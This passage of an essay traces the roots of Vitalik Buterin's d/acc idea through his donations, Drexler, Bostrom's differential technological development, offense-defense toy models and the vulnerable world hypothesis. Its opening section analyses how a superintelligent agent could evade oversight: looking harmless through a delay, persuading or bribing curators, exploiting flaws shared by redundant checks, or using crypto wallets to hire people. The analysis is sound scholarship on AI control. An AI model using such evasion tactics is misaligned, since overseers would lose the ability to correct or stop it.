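He had also become less enthusiastic about superrational agreements. He still found the theory interesting, but thought some people credited it with "magical properties". He didn't believe that public-goods problems would disappear if everyone adopted the right mindset.

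A deeper problem with the analogy is that people, not the "dumb system," saved The DAO. The contract failed, but investors got their money back because people as clever as the thief had time to respond and could change the ledger. An agent that could outthink everyone watching it might choose an action that looked harmless throughout a seven-day delay, or spend the week persuading the curators. If the action then caused harm, nobody could restore the physical world to an earlier state.

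Formal proofs hold up better, because no amount of intelligence makes a true theorem false. But a theorem covers only the system it describes, so a proof that a contract can't release money for seven days doesn't rule out bribing the curators. Redundancy helps less, because a smart attacker would search for a flaw that all the versions share.

Buterin's suggestions are therefore most useful against an agent roughly as capable as its overseers. Many dangerous systems fit that description, but an agent with an IQ of 6,000 would not.

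The essay was little known until Emerson Spartz reposted it in 2021 and offered $100 for any popular post that applied ideas from crypto to existential risk. One reader objected that controlling AI needn't involve a simple and inflexible system. Another answered that humanity is the dumb system compared with a superintelligence. That answer gives up the inflexible half of the analogy, because people, unlike smart contracts, can change their minds.

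Another objection was that crypto could make AI more dangerous. Opening a bank account usually requires identity documents, but any program can generate a key and hold cryptocurrency, so an AI could earn money and hire people without a bank. The reader who raised this objection wasn't sure it mattered much, since a self-improving AI might hijack the banking system just as easily. It matters more for weaker AIs, which could use a digital wallet long before they could hack a bank.

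Prisco has a more basic reservation about DAOs in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. He wants people, not inflexible software, to make important decisions. The rescue of The DAO supports his view, because people made the final decision.

### Where Buterin's money went

Buterin's donations are easier to trace than his reading. MIRI (2018) reported that he gave it ether worth $763,970 at the end of 2017, the largest donation in a fundraiser that brought in about $2.5 million. In the 2019 interview, he said that MIRI was the only group working on AI risk he had funded by then. He donated again on 12 May 2021, giving MIRI 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Nate Soares ran MIRI throughout this period.

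That same month Buterin made a much larger donation. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all the coins, unasked, as a marketing stunt. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* reports that he destroyed 90 percent of his coins, worth more than $6 billion on paper. He gave 50 trillion coins and 500 ether to CryptoRelief, a fund that the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started during India's second wave of Covid. The gift was worth more than $1 billion at market prices, but Fortune (2021) quoted a warning that it would raise much less because the market was too thin to absorb that many coins.

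Another large share went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark is its president, and Jaan Tallinn has been on its board since it began in 2014. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives the institute's revenue as $482,479 in 2020 and $549,531,672 in 2021.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and Buterin as the institute's "largest donor by far", with no formal or informal role in its decisions. Part of the money serves as an endowment. In 2024 the institute received $85,000 from individual and new donors, spent about $17 million, and covered the difference from that endowment.

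FLI also named a fellowship after Buterin, for PhD students who work on existential risk from AI. It offered $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research costs, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists fifteen students from the classes of 2022 to 2025, eight of them in the 2022 class. One of the fifteen, Caspar Oesterheld, had already published on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, the idea Buterin had recommended to DAO developers.

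The fellowship has become a way to keep researchers out of the leading AI companies. Fellows must promise to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join one that is racing to build superhuman AI without pushing for strong regulation. FLI names Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. It isn't taking applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program. Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions, so none of this is evidence of his opinions beyond his wish to support the field.

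Money for Covid relief led him to more practical work. In January 2022 CryptoRelief agreed to return $100 million to him, according to CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects* (2022). Nailwal's reason was that Buterin, who isn't Indian, could quickly put the money into "high risk/reward projects". Buterin co-founded Balvi to spend it.

A $300,000 grant from Balvi paid for work on air quality in schools, according to the UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools*. Balvi also gave the University of Maryland its largest cryptocurrency gift, for research on ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports that CryptoRelief provided another $90 million in June 2023 and that Buterin added $10 million of his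 own.

Buterin had been funding biological defense for almost two years when he proposed d/acc in November 2023. The biological part of d/acc may come more from Covid and his experience as a donor than from anything he read about AI.

### An outsider's view of effective altruism

Buterin admired effective altruism but did not quite join it. In the 2019 interview, he praised it for combining concern for people outside one's own tribe with attention to what works, and for making charity "cool to computer geeks". He named the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor people), MIRI, and a foundation for research on aging among the main recipients of his donations. In May 2021, he gave about $54 million in ether to GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement. In another interview, *Vitalik on science, his philanthropy and effective altruism*, he recommended 80,000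 Hours as his favorite resource.

Buterin also thought in 2019 that the movement had reached few people outside the technology industry, and that its reach shrank with distance from San Francisco. He thought it hadn't worked out its attitude to politics either. He understood why it kept its distance, since rival campaigns often cancel each other out, but thought it could do more. Wiblin replied that the movement was less dominated by technologists in Britain, Australia and continental Europe, and that 80,000 Hours already encouraged people to go into policy.

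Buterin called himself "more of an outsider" in that conversation to explain why he found it hard to tell serious researchers from overexcited ones. He wasn't renouncing the movement, though he differed from it more clearly in his philosophy. He agreed when Wiblin described him as a moral pluralist, and he preferred actions that look good from many points of view to following a single big idea. Asked whether AI-safety researchers should prepare for entirely new kinds of AI or study existing ones, he wanted them to do both. Someone with this outlook would naturally like vaccines and secure software, which are useful whether or not the worst predictions about AI come true.

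FLI's later work made him more wary of politics. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* (2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that his gift didn't mean he supported all the institute's policies. According to MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), he recalled FLI showing him a broad plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, and later moving toward cultural and political campaigns. He feared that large political campaigns would produce coercive and fragile solutions. He also pointed out that rules on dangerous technology often exempt national security agencies, which he considers a major source of the danger. He still praised some of FLI's recent work, but preferred the d/acc approach and had recently committed about $40 million to it.

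### From controlling agents to hardening the world

In 2016 Buterin was asking how to build better controls for an AI. In that approach, the designers know which agent they have to control, and they choose its goals, its delays and its off switch. D/acc assumes that some dangerous people and machines will be free to act, and mostly tries to make the rest of the world less vulnerable to them. To prevent an engineered pandemic, the 2016 approach would restrict an AI that could design the virus, while d/acc would clean the air and prepare vaccines.

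In a 2019 interview, Buterin worried that biological weapons could become more dangerous than nuclear ones because they might eventually be cheap enough to print at home. If that got bad enough, he saw only two stable outcomes. Either a totalitarian world government would inspect every advanced supply chain, or people would stop living in cities.

Buterin had calculated that if everyone spread out evenly over the Earth's land, there would be about 51 people per square kilometer, so a nuclear bomb that destroyed 100 square kilometers would kill around 5,000. At that density, he joked, hiring samurai would be a more cost-effective way to kill people. Wiblin objected that cities are too economically valuable for people to leave. Buterin replied that people would have a selfish reason to go, though he expected panic and broken supply chains along the way.

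Leaving the cities is a recognizable precursor of d/acc because it is a physical defense that needs no central authority, and each household that moves protects itself even if the neighbors stay. But people would lose most of what they value about cities. The air filters and ultraviolet lamps that Balvi began funding in 2022 offer some of the same protection with less sacrifice. The order of events suggests that Covid led Buterin to an alternative to the two bleak outcomes he had described, although he doesn't say so.

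People who wanted to connect crypto with AI safety were still using the 2016 essay in spring 2023 at Zuzalu, a gathering in Montenegro. *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, which came out of discussions there, opens with the essay's central question. The EA Forum also lists an announcement for an "unconference" on existential risk and crypto at Zuzalu. In his 2025 proposal for pausing AI hardware, Buterin returned to the idea of deliberately slowing a system down.

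Hardening the world avoids one weakness of the earlier approach, because a filter can block a virus even if whoever released it is smarter than the defenders. Hardening works less well against an agent that can look for an attack nobody has prepared for. If the attacker is a superintelligence, d/acc therefore faces the same problem that Buterin left unsolved in 2016.

Of the AI-risk thinkers Buterin knew, Tallinn has the longest documented connection with these ideas. Buterin thanked him for early comments on the 2016 essay, and more than seven years later thanked both Tallinn and Soares in *My techno-optimism*. By then, Buterin had donated to the organization Soares ran and to the one Tallinn helped govern. These contacts came early enough to have shaped d/acc.

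Tallinn's interests in 2016 were somewhat different. The essay credits him with proposing research on blockchains to solve global coordination problems, whereas much of the appeal of an air filter is that it works without global coordination. The essay also does not discuss which technologies people should develop first. That question is the subject of Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, and Buterin made it central only in 2023.

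## Differential technological development

Sixteen years before Bostrom named his principle, the engineer Eric Drexler asked in *Engines of Creation* (1986) how people should prepare for a technology that might kill them all. He was thinking of assemblers, hypothetical machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. An assembler could copy itself, and if each one did so every hour, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 hours. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost everything cheap, but he also feared that a hardy, omnivorous kind would get loose and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nobody has built such a machine, but his reasoning about which technologies should be developed first applies to others as well.

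### Shields before weapons

Drexler's proposed defense was the "active shield", a population of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. The danger would exist before this protection did, because engineers would need assemblers to build the shields, and because a replicator that only has to feed and multiply is far easier to design than a system that can stop all such replicators.

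Drexler considered several ways of stopping the research and rejected them all. If one country banned it, a less scrupulous country would take the lead. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and banned research, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps. Inspectors would also have to look for weapons too small to see. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror. He still wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while defenders prepared.

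Much of his plan is about how to use that time. Whoever built assemblers first (he hoped it would be an alliance of democracies) would give everyone restricted versions that could make only approved products. Outsiders would then have less reason to develop their own. Researchers and hobbyists would also get sealed, thumb-sized laboratories where they could safely test shields against replicators. The laboratories would burn their own contents if anyone broke in.

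As evidence that shields could work, Drexler pointed out that living things still hold off microbes after a billion years of competition. This shows that defense is possible, but not that it is reliable enough. Species survive plagues that kill many individuals, but a replicator that ate the biosphere would need to succeed only once. Drexler also expected automated engineers to do a million years of design work in one year. But whoever was ahead would have that advantage, and he warned of "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He hoped to control it with the usual tools of liberal democracy, including free speech and checks and balances.

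The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later published *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a chapter on "multipolar active shields". It argues that technological progress also raises the stakes, and it follows material on using "cryptocommerce" to help people cooperate. So people in Drexler's circle were also combining physical defense with ideas from cryptography.

### Bostrom's argument

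Bostrom tried out his argument on a Foresight audience in Palo Alto in April 2001. The Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* reproduces a note in which he offers a longer version for comment and wonders whether it could become a white paper for the institute. The published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which makes Drexler's influence likely, though Bostrom presents "differential technological development" as his own term and doesn't credit Drexler with the idea.

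The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, a ban probably won't stop people from developing it. Bostrom is thinking of a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and of technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories.
2. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone. With a weapon that copies itself, a single breach could be fatal.
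3. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which arrives first.
4. They should therefore slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

In nanotechnology, differential technological development means getting defenses ready before many independent powers can attack. In biotechnology, it means speeding up vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests while holding back biological weapons. More than twenty years later, Buterin's list still included vaccines and tests.

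In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. A monopoly can also slow the spread of a technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. The United States has used that monopoly to restrict what China can buy.

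Attempts to restrict technologies have had mixed results. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg recalls that the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Governments did better with lasers designed to blind people, which they banned in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but an imperfect ban can still slow a technology down, which is part of what Bostrom recommends.

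Solar power shows that people can also speed up a technology on purpose. The price of a panel fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled, according to Sandberg, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 percent. People who bought expensive early panels helped make cheap ones available sooner.

Bostrom also recommended some technologies because they would help with many dangers at once. They included surveillance, information technology, ways of making people smarter, and superintelligence. He knew superintelligence could be catastrophic, but he thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually. If it came before nanotechnology, it could shorten the period in which nanotechnology was dangerous and defenses weren't ready, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

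Nielsen doubts that many people would now count work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. He also points out that superintelligence would increase risk if it helped attackers more than defenders. He is equally surprised that surveillance is on the list, since he expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that dictators could abuse surveillance, and recommended that the public be able to monitor the agencies that conduct it.

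### The years in between

A simple model shows how much the order of arrival can matter. Suppose an attack technology arrives in 2040 and a complete defense in 2045, and each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If the attack arrives in year A and the defense in year D, and the annual risk is p, the total risk is

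1 − (1 − p)^(D − A)

Delaying the attack until 2043 leaves two dangerous years and cuts the risk to about 4 percent. Bringing the defense forward to 2042 has the same effect, because the risk depends only on the gap between the two. If the model were accurate, a government could choose the cheaper option. The table shows how the effects of the two options can differ.

| What happens | Exposed years | Annual risk | Total risk |
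|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Attack comes three years later | 2 | 2% | 4.0% |
| Defense comes three years earlier | 2 | 2% | 4.0% |
| Defense comes three years earlier, but the research also brings the attack forward by a year | 3 | 2% | 5.9% |
| Defense comes three years earlier, but people take twice the risk | 2 | 4% | 7.8% |
| Attack and defense both come three years later | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |

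Research on defense can easily help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities, sometimes in unpredictable ways.

People may also become less careful once they feel safer, much as a driver with good brakes might follow the next car more closely. Economists call this risk compensation. The EA Forum post *notes on risk compensation* explains the logic but leaves readers to judge where it applies. In the table, doubling the annual risk removes about two thirds of the benefit of an earlier defense.

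The last row shows the problem Drexler raised. If the defense depends on the same technology as the attack, delaying that technology postpones both and leaves the time between them unchanged. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for instance by designing the shields in advance.

When the defense is incomplete, delaying the attack reduces risk more than bringing the defense forward by the same amount. In an example where a 0.5 percent annual risk remains after the defense arrives, the total risk between 2040 and 2060 is about 16 percent without intervention. Bringing the defense forward by three years lowers it to 12 percent, while delaying the attack by three years lowers it to 11 percent, because the world also gets three years with no threat.

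Defense has an advantage in the number of people who have to cooperate. If twenty laboratories could each build a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of going ahead, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The same odds apply if twenty funders each have a 5 percent chance of paying for a defense. Sandberg calls the danger the unilateralist curse and observes that it becomes a blessing when the project is good. One funder may be enough to get a vaccine invented, though getting it to everyone requires many more people.

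The model also shows that Bostrom's case for early superintelligence depends on the assumption that hurrying does not make superintelligence much more dangerous. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and cuts the gap in nanotechnology from five years to two if it comes first. The combined risk is then about 14 percent, compared with 19 percent if nanotechnology comes first. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence itself to 20 percent, the combined risk is 23 percent, and waiting is safer.

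### Making the principle practical

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), the Oxford paper that Buterin cites in *My techno-optimism*, develops Bostrom's principle for research funders and regulators. It describes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. The examples here are from a chapter by Sandberg, a co-author of the paper.

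- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself. For example, carbon capture reduces the emissions of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing how the risky technology works. A seat belt protects a driver but leaves the engine alone.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as when manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

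D/acc draws on all three types of technology. Air filters are defensive, and the solar panels that Buterin praises are substitutes. The chips he proposes, which would stop working without regular authorization, would count as a safety technology.

The paper presents this approach as one part of responsible governance, not a replacement for it. Another name considered was "responsible innovation sequencing", according to the paper's announcement, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*. The name changed in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

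Planners have to predict what a technology will do, and they often can't. Sandberg recounts that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. A technology can also favor defenders without making people safer. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, points out that machine guns and trenches favored defenders in the First World War, but the result was a long and bloody stalemate.

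Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could predict that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg also considers it a good sign when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and improves on something that already exists.

Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers passes these tests, and Sandberg calls it a clear example of the principle. The response to the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 applied both halves of the principle, using secrecy to delay attackers and speeding up the move to new encryption.

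### When both sides improve

Most of these examples assume that people can speed up the defense more than the attack. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the Oxford paper, studied what happens when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their result for cybersecurity: further investment tends to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

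A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender have equally good tools for finding them. Each side finds any given flaw with probability q, independently of the other. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability

1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]¹⁰

When the tools find 1 percent of flaws, the attacker succeeds about 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the attacker succeeds 94 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the attacker again succeeds about 9 percent of the time, because the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker could find. Better tools for everyone can therefore make software much less safe before they make it safer.

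Giving defenders the best tools first would help a great deal, even when both sides use the same technology. If defenders can find 99 percent of flaws while attackers still find only 50 percent, attacks succeed only about 5 percent of the time. If attackers get the better tools first, they almost always succeed.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's encouraging result depends on companies investing in defense. A company that leaves its old software alone gets no protection from better tools elsewhere, and attackers can use those tools against it.

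The pattern also varies between fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that some military technologies, such as missiles, probably favor the attacker as investment grows. It suggests that some uses of AI could be similar, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

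*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that defensive AI can lose its advantage as attackers respond. It compares what another unit of AI investment does for each side using a ratio, R, which is below 1 when the defender's investment achieves more. R is the sum of how much AI strengthens attacks and an "erosion premium", which measures how much the attacker's AI weakens the defender's. The premium is zero until the defender invests in AI, since there is nothing to weaken. If attack strength contributes 0.8, each unit of the attacker's AI makes the defender's AI 10 percent less effective, and the defender has three units, R is 0.8 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.1, so further investment helps the attacker more.

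*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI. It argues that cures for engineered viruses lag behind the viruses, and that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all. It recommends spreading technologies that favor defense widely and restricting those that favor catastrophic attacks. In the toy model, however, defenders who have to fix every flaw can still succeed if their tools are good enough and people use them.

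*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacks, the damage they do and how likely anyone is to launch one. It concludes that the goal is to push the balance further toward defense wherever it now stands, so it may not be necessary to know which side is ahead. That is sensible, but people still have to tell which projects will shift the balance toward defense.

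### Nielsen's hard cases

Nielsen doubts that people can always tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. He has heard some well-informed people say that a brain-computer interface is "obviously" defensive, and others say it is obviously offensive. He thinks such disagreements matter because funders are already using the distinction to choose projects, and could end up creating more problems than they solve.

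Missile shields are one of his examples. Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" system was meant to protect the United States from Soviet missiles, but critics feared that it would make an American first strike more likely. A shield is much more useful to a country that starts the war. Suppose a country faces 1,000 missiles and has a shield that stops 90 percent of them. If the enemy launches them all, 100 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, only ten of the remaining 100 get through.

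Drexler had already suggested a way around this in 1986. His space-based shield would fire automatically at any mass missile launch and would have no means of identifying which side had launched. The countries involved could build it together, or let one another inspect its design and components. It would be credibly neutral in Buterin's later sense, because it would favor nobody, though rival governments might not trust it with their survival.

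A country can also use a vaccine as a weapon, by vaccinating its own soldiers and then releasing the disease, or by denying the vaccine to its enemies. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. Both forms of abuse depend on keeping the vaccine from other people, so publishing the recipe and helping others make it would reduce the danger. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Buterin's preference for open, decentralized technology favors this kind of sharing.

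Brain-computer interfaces are harder to classify. They might help people keep up with advanced AI, which is why Buterin recommended exploring them in 2023. They might also let a company or government influence someone's thoughts directly. Open designs would let experts check for hidden controls, but wouldn't protect an employee who had to wear the device at work. The risk depends heavily on who controls the interface and whether people can refuse it, which nobody can know when the research begins.

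Buterin's comparison with freedom, another useful idea with unclear boundaries, works well for vaccines, where the doubtful uses are exceptions. It works less well for superintelligence, a central case on which Buterin and Bostrom disagree. Bostrom placed it among the technologies most worth hastening, while Buterin considers it a possible cause of human extinction.

Nielsen still recommends using the principle, but with caution. He suggests getting independent judgments from people with different views and repeating the assessment as circumstances change, and he thinks prediction markets might help. Because these methods let people correct mistakes, they suit d/acc better than a fixed list of approved technologies.

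### Who gets to decide

Bostrom writes that how much people can affect the development of technology "depends on how we define 'we'". He mostly seems to have governments and their advisers in mind. He thinks a development that helps attack and defense equally is an advantage if it comes from "countries we identify as responsible", because it increases their lead over potential enemies. As a last resort, he would let a state or coalition use force against a country that refuses to control an extremely dangerous technology.

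Bostrom's definition doesn't test whether a defense gives someone too much power. An antiviral drug could meet the definition even if one ministry controlled every dose. Drexler worried about this problem more than Bostrom did, but he also wanted a trusted group to stay ahead. Nielsen tries to build a limit into the goal by asking how a liberal society could prioritize protective technologies while preserving its values. He adds that relying on technology to solve the problems technology creates shifts power toward the people who understand it.

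Buterin also departs from Bostrom by putting less weight on delay. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes d/acc as a version of Bostrom's idea that emphasizes speeding up defense more than slowing down offense. This is partly because Buterin dislikes central control. The Oxford paper, as quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, says that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinated actors lead its development. The paper adds that international organizations may have the most influence over technologies that affect global power.

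Anyone can make a better air filter without permission, but delaying a threat usually requires someone with the power to make others wait. Delay is still the only way to gain time when no good defense is in sight.

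## Whether dangerous technology requires surveillance

Some technologies may have no good defense, and slowing them down may only postpone the problem. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that civilization might not survive a sufficiently dangerous invention without much stronger policing, much stronger global government, or both. The policing he described would record nearly everything everyone does. The cypherpunks had organized to prevent that kind of surveillance, so two of d/acc's sources conflict on this point.

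### A bomb that anyone could build

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are good inventions, gray balls have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet to luck rather than care, and notes that a technology can't be uninvented.

In his main example, Bostrom supposes that atomic bombs had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine countries have the weapon. In Bostrom's example, anyone could have set off a nuclear chain reaction by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them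 why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the people it dismissed would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would have been harder still. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under strict surveillance, with punishments as harsh as execution on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

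According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
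- People's motives vary. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

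The table shows his four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes", the bomb made from glass and metal |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using a devastating weapon | "Safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain from doing a little harm | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C |
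| 0 | Well-meaning people misjudge a new technology | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

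### The freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks halting all research would be unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he recommends slowing the most dangerous kinds.

The second is to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from an easy weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the supply of attackers then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the halved supply and the original one. The chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

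The other two responses are extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and effective global governance to restrain states. Bostrom thinks the world would need both to protect itself against most vulnerabilities. Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent a safe first strike, for example, because the attacker would be a government.

To show what such policing might involve, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag," a device covered in cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. It uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts, and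 both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

Encryption would not protect privacy, because the cameras would see whatever people typed and read. This undermines Buterin's hope, taken from David Friedman, for a private online life. Bostrom even suggests that a clever "cryptoeconomic mechanism design" might be a black ball if it let criminal enterprises grow much larger.

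The tag would have to work almost perfectly. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the tags stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts, eight would succeed. Civilization could survive losing eight cities, but perhaps not the release of eight engineered viruses. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 percent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Officers under that pressure would probably arrest many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had disappeared, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

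### How far Bostrom endorses it

Bostrom does not recommend the freedom tag. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He claims only that the hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for them, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could leave dissenters unable to hide, and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress.

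He does, however, consider building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Such a system takes years to build, and the authorities might have only hours or days to respond if a blogger published a recipe for mass destruction without warning. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", but says the added risk might be worth accepting. In practice he suggests starting with narrower steps, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and doing more background checks. He also lists better air filters, which d/acc supporters would willingly build.

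Bostrom describes what it might take to survive the worst technologies, but leaves open whether survival would justify those measures. *The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay published on the blog No Set Gauge and the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates his position when it refers to his "proposal" that surveillance and a totalitarian world government might be necessary.

### Buterin's alternative

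Buterin's case against this kind of control has four steps:

1. Free government survives more easily where defense is easy.
2. Technology can give people the kind of protection that mountains and seas give.
3. Central authorities are themselves a source of danger, and the power to watch everyone would make them more dangerous.
4. People should therefore build defenses rather than watchers.

Buterin supports the first step with the example of Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum and many people don't know who the president is. He attributes this to good political strategy and mountainous terrain. He also cites Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands whose stateless societies the political scientist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He borrows the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime powers, which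 can trade freely behind a barrier of water, and continental powers, which live with the threat of invasion. The Eurasian steppes are his example of terrain that favors attackers and produces bad government.

The second step in the argument is a recommendation. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said people should "change the landscape" so that the world looks more like mountains and rivers and less like the Mongolian steppes.

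Buterin answered Bostrom directly in 2025. He quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag as an extreme case of pursuing safety without decentralization, and replies that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid as evidence, writing that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a political backlash that could last for decades. He adds that centralized control also takes milder forms, such as biotechnology companies keeping their work from public scrutiny.

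In the interview he had also worried about who would control a world body strong enough to stop companies from building superintelligence. He thought it could later ban other things, such as genetic engineering to make people smarter, and that every faction would try to seize it. He suggested that people who trust their own government imagine giving this power to a major government picked at random.

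This reply shows that Bostrom's remedy is dangerous, which Bostrom accepts, but not that defenses could cope with a black ball. Covid's origin is unresolved, and if the virus came from a government-funded laboratory, that would be a good argument for letting outsiders inspect laboratories. Inspection is also a form of surveillance, but of officials rather than everybody.

### Do mountains make people free?

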